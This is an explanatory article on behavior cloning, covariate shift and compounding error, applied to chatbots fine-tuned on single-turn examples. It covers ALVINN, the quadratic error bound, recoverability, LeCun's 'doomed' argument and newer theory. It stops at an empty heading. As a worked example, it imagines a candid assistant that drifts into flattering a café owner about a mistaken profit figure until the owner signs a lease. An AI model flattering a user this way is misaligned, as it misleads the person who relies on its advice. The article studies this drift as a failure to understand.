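# Compounding error and covariate shift in chatbots trained on single-turn examples

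## How is fine-tuning a chatbot on written examples a case of behavior cloning?

Behavior cloning trains a model to predict an expert's action in a given situation, using recordings that pair each situation with what the expert did. It is the simplest kind of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn from demonstrations instead of from a score. Companies that build chatbots use it under the name supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write replies of the kind the developer wants, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies like them.

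Behavior cloning has a well-known weakness in robotics. A system trained to copy an expert driver makes a small mistake, ends up somewhere the expert never went, and then steers even worse. A chatbot that learned to be candid or calm from short written examples might have the same weakness in long conversations.

### The van

Papers on imitation learning cite ALVINN as a founding case of behavior cloning. Dean Pomerleau built this small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted Chevy van, but the first version did not copy a human driver. *ALVINN* (1988) reports that he trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. On new simulated pictures, the network chose a curve within two steps of the correct one, out of 45 options, about 90% of the time. It also drove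 the real van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau planned to have the network learn from a person, but he already recognized that a network shown only accurate driving would not see how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes a version that did learn from a person. Somebody drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes, while the network took each camera image as input and the driver's steering at that moment as the target. Afterwards it could steer on stretches of road it had not seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. But the raw recordings had two faults. The first was that they had no examples of steering back from the edge, because a competent driver keeps to the middle. Pomerleau created these examples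 with software that shifted every image to the left and right, in seven steps of a quarter of a metre each way, and adjusted the steering target to match. The second was that a long straight stretch gave the network so many near-identical images that it lost what it had learned about bends, so Pomerleau kept a varied store of 200 recent scenes to train on.

That repair worked because the right steering for a shifted picture can be calculated using geometry. Nobody has a similar formula for the right reply in a conversation that has gone slightly wrong.

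### The vocabulary

The expert is the source of the behavior, and the student is the model that learns to copy it. The state is the student's input at a given moment, and the action is what it does next. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The expert and the student each have one. The horizon is the number of steps in an episode, such as a drive or a conversation.

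Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the most basic form of the method as a search for the policy that disagrees with the expert least often on the recorded steps:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_h(x_h^i) \neq a_h^i\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, $H$ the horizon, $x_h^i$ the state at step $h$ of episode $i$, $a_h^i$ the expert's action there, and $\Pi$ the set of policies the student can represent. The sum includes only states that the expert reached, not those the student reaches once it acts for itself. Foster and colleagues allow any policy, good or bad, to be the expert, so the term means only "the behavior to copy".

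### From steering to talking

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that says kindly but plainly when the user is wrong. Writers produce several thousand single-turn examples, each with one user message and one reply. In one example, a user plans to treat a cold with last year's leftover antibiotics, and the reply explains, without scolding, that antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds. The developer wants to teach a disposition, a stable tendency in how the model responds, rather than medicine, and hopes this disposition will carry over to subjects the writers never thought of. After training, a user talks to the assistant for 40 turns about opening a café.

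Each part of the van's problem has a counterpart in chatbot fine-tuning, but at two scales. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so an action can be a single token or a whole reply. *ATPO* (2026), a paper on medical dialogue, treats each reply as a large action made up of smaller ones.

| | The van | Within a reply | Within a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | the human driver | the writer of the examples | the same writer |
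| Student | the steering network | the language model | the language model |
| State | the camera image | the conversation so far and the part of the reply already written | everything up to and including the latest user message |
| Action | a steering direction | the next token | the whole reply |
| What changes the state | the van's own motion, and the road | the new token | the reply, and then the user's answer |
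| Horizon | steering decisions in a drive | tokens in the reply | turns in the conversation |

Within a reply, each action adds one token, and the next state is the old text plus that token. Between replies, the next state also depends on what the user writes. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) write the state at turn $h$ as the transcript $s_h = (x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{h-1}, y_{h-1}, x_h)$, where each $x$ is a user message and each $y$ is an assistant reply. The assistant draws a reply $y_h \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_h)$, and the user then answers with $x_{h+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)$. Here $T$ represents the user, whose answers the assistant can influence but not control. Unlike a road, which keeps its shape however a van steers, a user reacts to what the assistant says, and may respond to a correction by thanking it, arguing or sulking.

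An authored example thus has two horizons. Counted in tokens it may be a demonstration a hundred steps long. Counted in turns it has a horizon of one, the case that Gao and colleagues call a contextual bandit: one state and one action, with no later state for the action to affect. The café conversation has a horizon of 40. (From here on, horizons are in turns unless tokens are named.)

### Why the training objective is the same

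Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the procedure as a form of imitation learning, defines the loss as the average, over all the written examples, of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's policy, $x$ the prompt, $k$ the number of tokens in the written reply, $y_t$ the $t$-th of them and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that. At each position the formula takes the probability that the model gave to the token the writer actually used, and charges the negative logarithm of it. A probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The user's words usually serve as input only. *Story Imprinting* offers a recent case: in *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on single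 exchanges in which the assistant tells a story about characters with some marked trait, computed the loss on the assistant's message alone, and then looked for the trait in the assistant itself, partly in conversations of several turns. Where the training data do contain longer conversations, the same convention can apply to each turn. The training run in *Terrarium* (2026) scored every assistant turn and masked what came from the user.

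In the formula, $y_{<t}$ stands for the writer's tokens before position $t$. The model is trained to predict the next token from these, even where it would have begun the sentence differently. This is called teacher forcing.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, show that teacher forcing is behavior cloning with a particular choice of loss. They take the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and appending the token as the change of state. They assume that the training text came from an ideal policy $o$, which they call the oracle and which plays the expert's part. Behavior cloning then minimizes

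$$L^{BC}(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_o^t}\left[\, l(s_t, \pi; o) \,\right]$$

where $T$ is the horizon in tokens, $d_o^t$ is the distribution of states that the oracle reaches at step $t$, and $l$ is the cost of failing to mimic the oracle in such a state. The general method leaves $l$ open. Set it to the expected negative log-probability that the model gives to the oracle's next token, and the expression becomes the ordinary language-modeling loss. For their later analysis Arora and colleagues switch to the logarithm of the ratio between the oracle's probability and the model's, so that the oracle itself scores zero. The two versions differ by the oracle's own unpredictability, which no change to the model's parameters can affect, and so the same model minimizes both.

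The proof for tokens extends to whole replies because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Minimizing the fine-tuning loss is therefore also behavior cloning with log loss when the action is the entire reply.

When the model generates text for a user, the relevant loss has the same form, except that the states come from $d_\pi^t$, the distribution that the model's own choices produce, instead of $d_o^t$. Arora and colleagues borrow bounds on error growth from robotics and measure the growth in GPT-2, a small early language model. The equivalence alone shows that the two problems have the same form, but not whether errors grow or how much damage they do. There is reason to expect the amount of damage to differ, because a chatbot has been pre-trained on an enormous amount of text before fine-tuning, much of it written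 by people recovering from mistakes and misunderstandings, while ALVINN had no comparable pre-training.

### Covariate shift, exposure bias, compounding error

Writers on this subject often use these terms interchangeably. Covariate shift is the broadest term. It means that the situations met in use differ from those in training, while the right response to any given situation stays the same. Pomerleau saw a clear case when a network trained on gently curving synthetic roads faltered at a sharp bend on a real one. The road caused that shift, not the network's earlier steering.

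Exposure bias is the covariate shift that arises in text generation because a model trains on given text and then has to continue its own. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described this mismatch and warned that an early mistake could lead a model into states it had never seen in training. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named it exposure bias. Both groups had short outputs in mind, such as image captions. Gao and colleagues make the same point about dialogue, where a model trained on conversations containing another model's replies will face different histories once the earlier replies are its own.

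Compounding error is growth in the error rate that occurs because earlier errors make later ones more likely. It requires a feedback loop, in which a model's actions affect its later inputs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car that learns from recordings in which braking at one moment almost always predicts braking at the next. If the car brakes once by mistake, that braking becomes an input that leads it to keep braking. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists several possible causes of the first mistake: a model too limited to copy the expert exactly, too few demonstrations, chance events in the environment, and faults in the demonstrations themselves.

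Covariate shift can occur without compounding error. The student may cope with unfamiliar states, or do somewhat worse in them at a rate unrelated to its past mistakes. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three cases by difficulty. If the student can represent the expert's policy exactly and has enough data, its error falls to zero and no feedback loop starts. If it cannot, but the expert visited every kind of state at least occasionally, the shift multiplies the errors by a bounded factor. The worst case is unavoidable only when the student cannot match the expert and also reaches states the expert never visited. A measured shift is therefore weak evidence of compounding. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), for instance, the histories of cloned software agents moved further from the expert's as a task went on, but this does not show how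 much earlier mistakes made later ones more likely.

Compounding is also different from accumulation. Suppose the candid assistant has a slip rate of 2%, the chance of leaving character on any turn, and a slip has no effect on later turns. Over 40 turns, the expected number of bad replies is 0.8, and the chance of at least one is about 55%. Long conversations go wrong more often than short ones, but a bad reply is no more likely on turn 40 than on turn 1. Detecting compounding also requires the recovery rate, the chance per turn of returning to character after leaving it. In this example it would be 98%. If it were 50%, a bad reply would be 25 times as likely right after a slip as after a good reply.

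### What a failure looks like in the café conversation

An out-of-character reply is one that an expert with the wanted disposition would not have given to the same history. Suppose that at turn 9 the user counts the first month's takings as profit. A candid expert would kindly point out that rent and wages must be subtracted first. Congratulating the user would be out of character, as would qualifying the correction so heavily that the user misses it. A contemptuous correction would also be out of character, because the examples taught kindness as well as candor. Conceding the point would be fine if the user showed that a relative was lending the premises and doing the work for free. An honest factual mistake that the expert might also have made is a different kind of failure.

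Suppose the assistant flatters the user at turn 30. A forty-turn conversation about a café may be unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, in which case the assistant might have flattered the user even if all its earlier replies had been good. Another possibility is that it let the profit mistake pass at turn 9, and its own approving words in the history made further approval more likely. The user may also have sounded hurt at every correction for ten turns, making the assistant less willing to correct them. All three would count as persona drift, the usual name for a measured change in a model's character over a conversation, whatever the cause. We can start to separate these causes by rewriting the assistant's earlier replies as the expert would have written them, leaving the user's messages unchanged, and generating turn 30 again. If the flattery disappears, the assistant's earlier words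 were part of the cause. If it stays, the length and subject of the conversation or the user's pressure were enough to produce it.

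## Why would small errors grow over a conversation?

A model can copy an expert almost perfectly on recorded data and still fail once it acts alone. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a racing game in which a simple predictor learned to steer from recordings of a person driving. It did about as well on new recordings as on its training data, so it had not just memorized them. But when it drove the car itself, it failed three or four times a lap, and training on more recordings of good driving did not fix this. The errors compounded because each one took the car closer to the edge of the track, where the person had rarely driven.

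*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes how mistakes can accumulate. Suppose the student disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of turns, measured in the situations that the expert reaches. If a mistake had no effect on later turns, a conversation of $T$ turns would contain $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average. Ross and Bagnell proved that when mistakes do affect later turns, the average can be as high as about $T^2\epsilon$. For an assistant with a 1% error rate in a 40-turn conversation, that could mean about 16 bad replies instead of 0.4.

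### Deriving the bound

The proof needs a cost between 0 and 1 for each turn. For the candid assistant, let an out-of-character reply cost 1 and any other reply cost 0, however it is worded. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ produces all $T$ replies, $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat{\pi}$ for the student. Assume for now that the expert has demonstrated whole conversations. (Single-turn examples demonstrate only the first turn, which is a separate problem.) Let $\epsilon_t$ be the student's chance of a mistake at turn $t$ in the states that the expert reaches at that turn, and $\epsilon$ the average of these chances over all turns. The result is

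$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

*Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) sets out the proof line by line. It has four steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the student has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states that the expert reaches. The chance that its first mistake comes at turn $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$.
2. It follows that the chance of at least one mistake before turn $t$ is at most $\epsilon_1 + \ldots + \epsilon_{t-1}$.
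3. If the student has already made a mistake, assume the worst and charge the full cost of 1 for turn $t$. If it has not, the only extra cost comes from a first mistake at turn $t$ itself. Together, the extra cost at turn $t$ is at most $\epsilon_1 + \ldots + \epsilon_t$.
4. Add this up over all turns:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_i \le T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\epsilon_i = T^2\epsilon$$

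One factor of $T$ arises because the student has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake can spoil up to $T$ turns.

*Lecture 2*, a student's notes on a Berkeley course, has a quicker version for the case where the error rate is the same at every turn. Let $M_T$ be the most mistakes to expect in $T$ turns. With probability $\epsilon$ the student slips immediately and loses all $T$ turns. Otherwise it is in the same position as before with one turn fewer:

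$$M_T = \epsilon T + (1-\epsilon)M_{T-1}$$

Unrolling this gives $T$ terms, none larger than $\epsilon T$, so the total cannot exceed $\epsilon T^2$.

The second factor of $T$ depends on how we measure harm. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the proof to tasks where only final success or failure matters. A deviation can then add at most 1 to the total loss, instead of 1 at every later step, so the bound shrinks to $T\epsilon$. If we only care whether the user in the café conversation signs a ruinous lease, a 1% error rate allows at most a 40% chance of that. The quadratic bound applies if we care about every flattering reply along the way.

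### A student that is as bad as the bound allows

Janson's (2024) Harvard lecture *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* gives a three-state example in which the loss really is quadratic. The expert starts in the first state, moves to the second and stays there, earning one point per step. The student makes the right move from the first state with probability $1 - T\epsilon$ and otherwise goes to the third, where it stays and earns nothing. The expert would act differently in the third state but never goes there, so no demonstration shows the student what to do.

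On the expert's states, this student has an average error rate of only $\epsilon$. It errs with probability $T\epsilon$ on the first step and never on the others, so the average over $T$ steps is $T\epsilon / T = \epsilon$. But if $\epsilon$ is 1% and $T$ is 40, the student has a 40% chance of going wrong on the first step and losing the remaining 39 points. Its expected loss is therefore 15.6 points, close to the bound of 16.

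The example assumes that the student makes all its mistakes at the start, when they can do the most damage. If the 1% error rate is spread evenly over the turns, the double sum in step 4 is $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, or 8.2 bad replies. That is about half the bound, but still roughly twenty times the 0.4 we would get without compounding.

Janson's example proves that no better general guarantee can be derived from the average error rate alone. It doesn't show that ordinary students behave this way, and often they don't. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behavior cloning solved the common imitation-learning benchmarks well when they did not restrict the size of the model. They attributed this to the tasks being too easy to show any compounding. The theorem is therefore a poor forecast. A forecast requires knowing what happens after a mistake, and the proof assumes the worst case instead.

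### What happens after a slip

A two-state chain is about the simplest model that includes recovery. The assistant is either in character or out of character. On each turn it leaves character with slip rate $s$ or, if it is already out, returns with recovery rate $r$. If $b_t$ is the chance that it is out of character at turn $t$, then

$$b_t = (1-b_{t-1})\,s + b_{t-1}(1-r), \qquad b_0 = 0$$

and the sum of $b_t$ over the conversation is the expected number of out-of-character turns. The table uses a slip rate of 1%. These numbers are an illustration; nobody measured them on a real chatbot.

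| Recovery rate per turn | Average length of a lapse | Out-of-character turns in 40 | Out-of-character turns in 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the rest of the conversation | 7.2 | 25.3 |
| 1% | 100 turns, if the conversation lasts that long | 6.4 | 20.4 |
| 10% | 10 turns | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 2 turns | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 99% (a slip has no effect on the next turn) | about 1 turn | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The assistants in this table would all score 99% on a test of first replies. Over 40 turns, the worst produces 18 times as many bad replies as the best. Doubling the length of the conversation multiplies the number of bad replies by 3.5 in the top row and by 2 in the bottom row.

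For the assistant in the top row, halving the slip rate to 0.5% would cut the bad turns from 7.2 to 3.8. Keeping the slip rate the same but raising the recovery rate from zero to 10% would cut them to 2.9. *Lecture 2* points out that, oddly, imitation learning can work better when the demonstrations contain more mistakes, provided that they also show the recoveries. Pomerleau's shifted road images added both to the van's training data.

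An average also doesn't show how unevenly out-of-character turns are spread across conversations. If the assistant never recovers from a slip, it has a 67% chance of getting through 40 turns without one. The other third of conversations average about 22 out-of-character turns each. Someone who tries the assistant in two or three long conversations could easily see nothing wrong.

The 1% row has a history. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen as one of two proofs that the bound is tight. In his example, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before it. It errs at rate $\epsilon$ when its input is the correct previous item, but in use its input is its own previous prediction. The expected number of mistakes over $T$ items is

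$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The two-state chain gives the same formula when the slip rate and the recovery rate both equal $\epsilon$. Such a student can recover only by making a second error that happens to put it back on the right track. The number of mistakes grows with the square of the length for short sequences, but the share of items that are wrong eventually levels off at half.

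The chain's error rate typically levels off. In a very long conversation, the share of out-of-character turns approaches $s/(s+r)$. In the 10% row, that share climbs from 1% to about 9% and then stays there. Bagnell similarly says that the $T$ in the bound is best read as how long one mistake can keep causing trouble, which may be much shorter than the whole task. In the chain, that time averages $1/r$ turns.

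A chain with two states is crude, of course. A lapse might not put the assistant firmly out of character, and might only make the next lapse a little more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) has a model of this kind for errors in step-by-step reasoning. The chance of failure at step $t$ is a base rate $\bar{q}$ plus a coefficient $c$ times the sum of all the earlier chances of failure, which works out to

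$$q_t \approx \bar{q}\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With a base rate of 1% and $c$ at 0.05, the failure rate reaches 6.7% at turn 40, and the conversation contains about 1.2 failures instead of 0.4. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data. The formula is also invalid once it predicts a probability above 1. The paper warns that if some steps are harder than others, earlier errors can do harm without the failure rate rising steadily, because an easy stretch may hide the effect. The same is true of conversations.

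### Can anyone repair the mistake?

The recovery rate describes what the student does after a slip. There is a separate question of whether even the expert could put things right. Ross and colleagues give this a formal definition, which later work calls recoverability. Let $Q_k(s,a)$ be the expected cost of the remaining $k$ turns if the assistant gives reply $a$ in state $s$ and the expert writes every reply after that. Then $u$ is the smallest number for which

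$$Q_{T-t+1}(s,a) - Q_{T-t+1}(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u$$

holds at every turn $t$, for every reply $a$ and every state $s$ that the student might reach at that turn. In words, $u$ is the most that one wrong reply can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the expert can bring the conversation back within a few turns to roughly where it would have been anyway. In the worst case it is as large as the number of turns.

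Suppose the assistant in the café conversation congratulates the user on the mistaken profit figure. If the expert takes over on the next turn, it can say that the congratulations came too soon and go through the missing costs. The user is briefly annoyed, and the conversation has lost about one turn. But if the user has already signed a five-year lease after reading the congratulations, an apology won't cancel it. A contemptuous reply can be just as hard to repair, since a user who feels mocked may stop mentioning the numbers that most need checking. Some lapses also change what the user wants. After enough praise, the user may stop asking whether the plan is sound and ask only for help presenting it to a bank.

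The value of $u$ therefore depends on what the cost function measures. If it counts only out-of-character replies, $u$ cannot exceed 1, because the expert's later replies are in character by definition, even after the lease is signed. If it counts what happens to the user, $u$ can be very large. A study that scores each reply separately will treat the premature congratulations and the insult as equally easy to repair.

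Low $u$ helps, but it isn't enough to keep errors from compounding under behavior cloning. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is the student's error rate in the states the student itself reaches. Methods such as DAgger, in which the expert labels those states, aim to make that rate small. Plain cloning only controls the error rate in the expert's states, so an assistant may never learn to write an apology that the expert could easily have written.

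Spencer and colleagues also give a bound for the case where the expert visits every kind of state at least occasionally, which is a demanding condition. If no state is more than $C$ times as common in the student's conversations as in the expert's, the extra cost of plain cloning is at most

$$\min(TCu\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon)$$

With $C$ at 3 and $u$ at 1, a 1% error rate over 40 turns allows 1.2 bad replies, far below 16.

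### "Doomed" language models

A simpler argument about growing errors has reached a much wider audience. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, argues that models which write one token at a time are doomed. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the formula from his slides. If each token has a chance $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

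$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

At an error rate of 1% per token, only about 37% of 100-token answers would be correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) presents this calculation before criticizing the argument it illustrates.

LeCun's formula rests on different assumptions from Ross and Bagnell's result, though readers sometimes confuse the two. LeCun assumes that errors are independent, so they can accumulate, but one error doesn't make the next more likely. Ross and Bagnell allow errors to depend on each other in any way. LeCun's formula gives the chance of never making an error, which in the table above is 67% over 40 turns in every row, whatever the recovery rate. To conclude that an answer with at least one error is wrong, LeCun also has to assume that no error can be undone.

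LeCun has acknowledged part of this, calling independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes along, and most of the published replies develop that idea. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer and later correct it. The chance that the answer is wrong can therefore fall after rising, which the formula does not allow.

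*Beyond Exponential Decay* adds a second objection, that tokens are not equally important. It cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend meaningfully on distant context, and argues that the coherence of a long answer depends on a small number of key tokens. If only nine tokens in a 100-token answer could ruin it, each with a 1% chance of doing so, the answer would be right 91% of the time, compared with 37% if all 100 could.

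The simple formula also makes coherent multi-page answers hard to explain. At an error rate of 1% per token, a 2,000-token answer would be correct about twice in a billion attempts. For even half of such answers to be correct, the rate of fatal errors would have to be below 0.04% per token. Either models rarely make errors that matter or they repair many of them, and we can't tell which from the length of a good answer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and proposes to settle the question by measuring whether, in systems where a checker guides the language model, a formula that allows for recoverable errors fits the results better than $(1-e)^n$ does.

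LeCun's defenders have a better argument, which does not assume that errors are independent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) bases it on exposure bias, in which a single error corrupts the text that every later token depends on. The harm depends on how often the model recovers from an error. The paper also accepts any output that is close enough to the reference, so one error does not necessarily ruin the whole output. This criterion suits conversations well, because one flattering reply in forty does not make the other 39 worthless.

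The replies about self-correction are convincing for arithmetic and code, but it is less clear that they apply to character. A model can notice a wrong sum because it contradicts other numbers on the page, and a broken program because it fails its tests. When an assistant has flattered the user, the transcript may show no sign of a mistake, since the user is pleased and the conversation flows. To recognize the flattery as a mistake, the model would have to rely on the same disposition that just failed to prevent it.

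## Does newer theory still predict that errors grow?

Newer theory does not always predict that errors grow. Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that the harm from behavior cloning need not grow with the length of a conversation if the student trains with log loss and can copy the expert exactly. Papers from 2025 and 2026 examine what happens when the student cannot copy the expert exactly, or when the expert makes mistakes.

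### Comparing whole conversations

The quadratic bound starts from the average chance of a mistake per turn. Foster and colleagues start from the probabilities of entire conversations. Let $P^{\pi^*}(\tau)$ be the probability of conversation $\tau$ when the expert writes the assistant's replies, and $P^{\hat\pi}(\tau)$ its probability when the student does. The squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions is

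$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}) = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{P^{\hat\pi}(\tau)} - \sqrt{P^{\pi^*}(\tau)}\right)^2$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if no conversation could come from both.

Log loss suits this comparison. The log-probability of a conversation is the sum of the log-probabilities of the assistant's replies, plus terms for the user's messages that don't depend on the student's parameters. Minimizing log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded conversations, taken whole, most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood and have long known how fast it converges. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

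$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded conversations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the student can represent. The horizon does not appear.

With 5,000 recorded conversations and a log term of 50, for example, the squared distance is at most 0.02, so the distance is at most about 0.14. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that on any score between 0 and 1, the student's average is at most that distance below the expert's. If the score is the share of replies that are in character, the student falls at most about 14 percentage points below the expert, whether conversations last 4 turns or 400. For a deterministic expert, who always answers the same history in the same way, Foster and colleagues prove a tighter limit of four times the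 squared distance, or 8 points here.

The theorem is useful for showing how the error depends on length, but much less useful for estimating how large the error would be in a real chatbot, so these numbers are not a forecast. With $\delta$ at 1%, a log term of 50 corresponds to about $5 \times 10^{19}$ policies. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has a log term of about 11 billion, and with a term that large, the theorem would guarantee nothing from 5,000 conversations. Large networks learn from far less data than this kind of counting suggests, and researchers are still working out why.

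The result also depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites work showing that log loss is not enough when a deterministic expert's actions are continuous, as steering angles are. This difficulty affects robots but not chatbots, which choose from a finite vocabulary.

### What happened to the worst case?

The student in Janson's three-state example went wrong on 40% of its first steps, which averaged out to only 1% over 40 steps. The quadratic bound has to cover such a student because it depends only on the average. But 5,000 recorded conversations contain 5,000 first turns, and a policy that got 40% of them wrong would fit the recordings very badly. Training would lead to a better policy, as long as the student can represent one.

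For a deterministic expert, the general proof uses the chance that student and expert disagree at least once in a conversation. Their histories are identical until the first disagreement, so this chance is the same whichever one writes the replies. An error rate measured on the expert's conversations therefore applies to the student's own without any multiplying factor. In a conversation with a disagreement, the student can lose at most the total reward $R$.

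The choice of loss matters most when training is imperfect. If the student can match every recorded step of a deterministic expert, counting disagreements gives a guarantee similar to that of log loss. If the student falls slightly short, the leftover error can be multiplied by the horizon when training counts disagreements. Foster and colleagues show that under log loss, the leftover error adds to the total without that multiplication.

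### What still depends on length

Foster and colleagues separate accumulation from compounding by distinguishing sparse rewards, whose total stays within a fixed range, from dense rewards, where each turn can earn a point. They also distinguish students that use the same parameters at every step from those that use separate parameters for each. The table shows how their bound on lost reward grows with the horizon $H$, for a deterministic expert and a fixed number of demonstrations.

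| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: total reward in a fixed range | no growth | $H$ |
| Dense: up to one point per turn | $H$ | $H^2$ |

A chatbot uses one network for every turn, so it belongs in the left column. The bound allows twice as many bad replies in a conversation twice as long, so the share of replies that can be bad stays the same.

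Human authors rarely write the same reply twice, and the worst case is harder when the expert's choices vary. Suppose the student may lose at most one point more than the expert over a conversation, with one point at stake per turn and a log term of 50. If the expert is deterministic, 16,000 recorded conversations are enough for 40 turns and 32,000 for 80. If the expert's choices vary, the general bound requires 160,000 for 40 turns and 640,000 for 80. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this quadratic growth in every case.

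The trouble comes from variation in reward, though, not in wording. A candid author may correct the café owner's profit figure in many ways. If all of them count as in character, and the author never leaves character later, the relevant variance is zero and the requirement is again roughly proportional to length. The slower rate applies when some of the expert's random choices earn more reward than others.

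### A test with brackets

Foster and colleagues trained students to control a simulated walking figure and to play an Atari game, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. With total reward scaled to a fixed range, the students' losses stayed about the same or fell slightly as the horizon grew.

Their language experiment gave a less clear result. They trained a small transformer, the expert, from scratch to complete strings of three kinds of bracket by closing every open bracket in the correct order, so "([])" is valid but "([)]" is not. A second transformer, the student, had the same architecture but random starting weights. It learned from the expert's output and scored one point for each valid string. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the student fell further behind the expert as the strings got longer.

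Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complicated policy, which raises the log term even though $H$ is absent from the formula. They show that a rough proxy for complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, also rose with length. The explanation is plausible, but this correlation is weak evidence for it. A long conversation may resemble the bracket task more than the walking task, since a candid reply at turn 30 can depend on a figure the user gave at turn 3.

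They also apply their theory to the claim that next-token prediction is doomed. If errors grow in practice, they expect the cause to be the architecture, the data or the training procedure, not next-token prediction itself.

### When the student cannot copy the expert

Everything so far assumes that the student can represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when it can't, a case called misspecification, errors can grow with length again. In their examples, the student could represent a policy within a squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert's, but log loss selects one whose squared distance is on the order of $H\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps, and more demonstrations do not fix this. If the best available policy is at a squared distance of 0.001, the selected one could be at around 0.04 after 40 steps and 0.4 after 400.

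Minimizing log loss can select a poor student because it heavily penalizes giving a low probability to anything the expert did. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) explain in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that this pushes the student to cover the expert's full range of behavior. A student with limited capacity might do better to concentrate on the part it can copy well.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that fits the student one step at a time can guarantee a factor better than proportional to $H$. This covers every training objective that adds up separate losses for each token, and some interactive methods. But their proof uses students with separate parameters for each step, and the mismatch in it is tiny. At 40 steps, the best policy has a squared distance of about one in a trillion, and 40 times that is still harmless. The theorem therefore rules out a better general guarantee but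 doesn't show that a realistic student would suffer from the growth. Their examples for ordinary log loss are more worrying because the mismatch can be large enough to matter.

A method called the $\rho$-estimator avoids this growth. It compares candidate policies in pairs, using the probabilities of whole demonstrations, but the search is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can make the factor nearly independent of length, even for a simple family of language models.

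Other results are more favorable because they measure or assume something different. Liu and colleagues report that Xu and others (2026) obtained a factor that does not depend on length for ordinary log loss, measuring the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This does not contradict the result above, because that divergence penalizes missing probabilities much more heavily, so even the best available student may already be far from the expert by this measure. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a result by Viano and colleagues that does not require the student to be able to represent the expert's policy, as long as the learner can represent how valuable each action is.

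### Small students and strong authors

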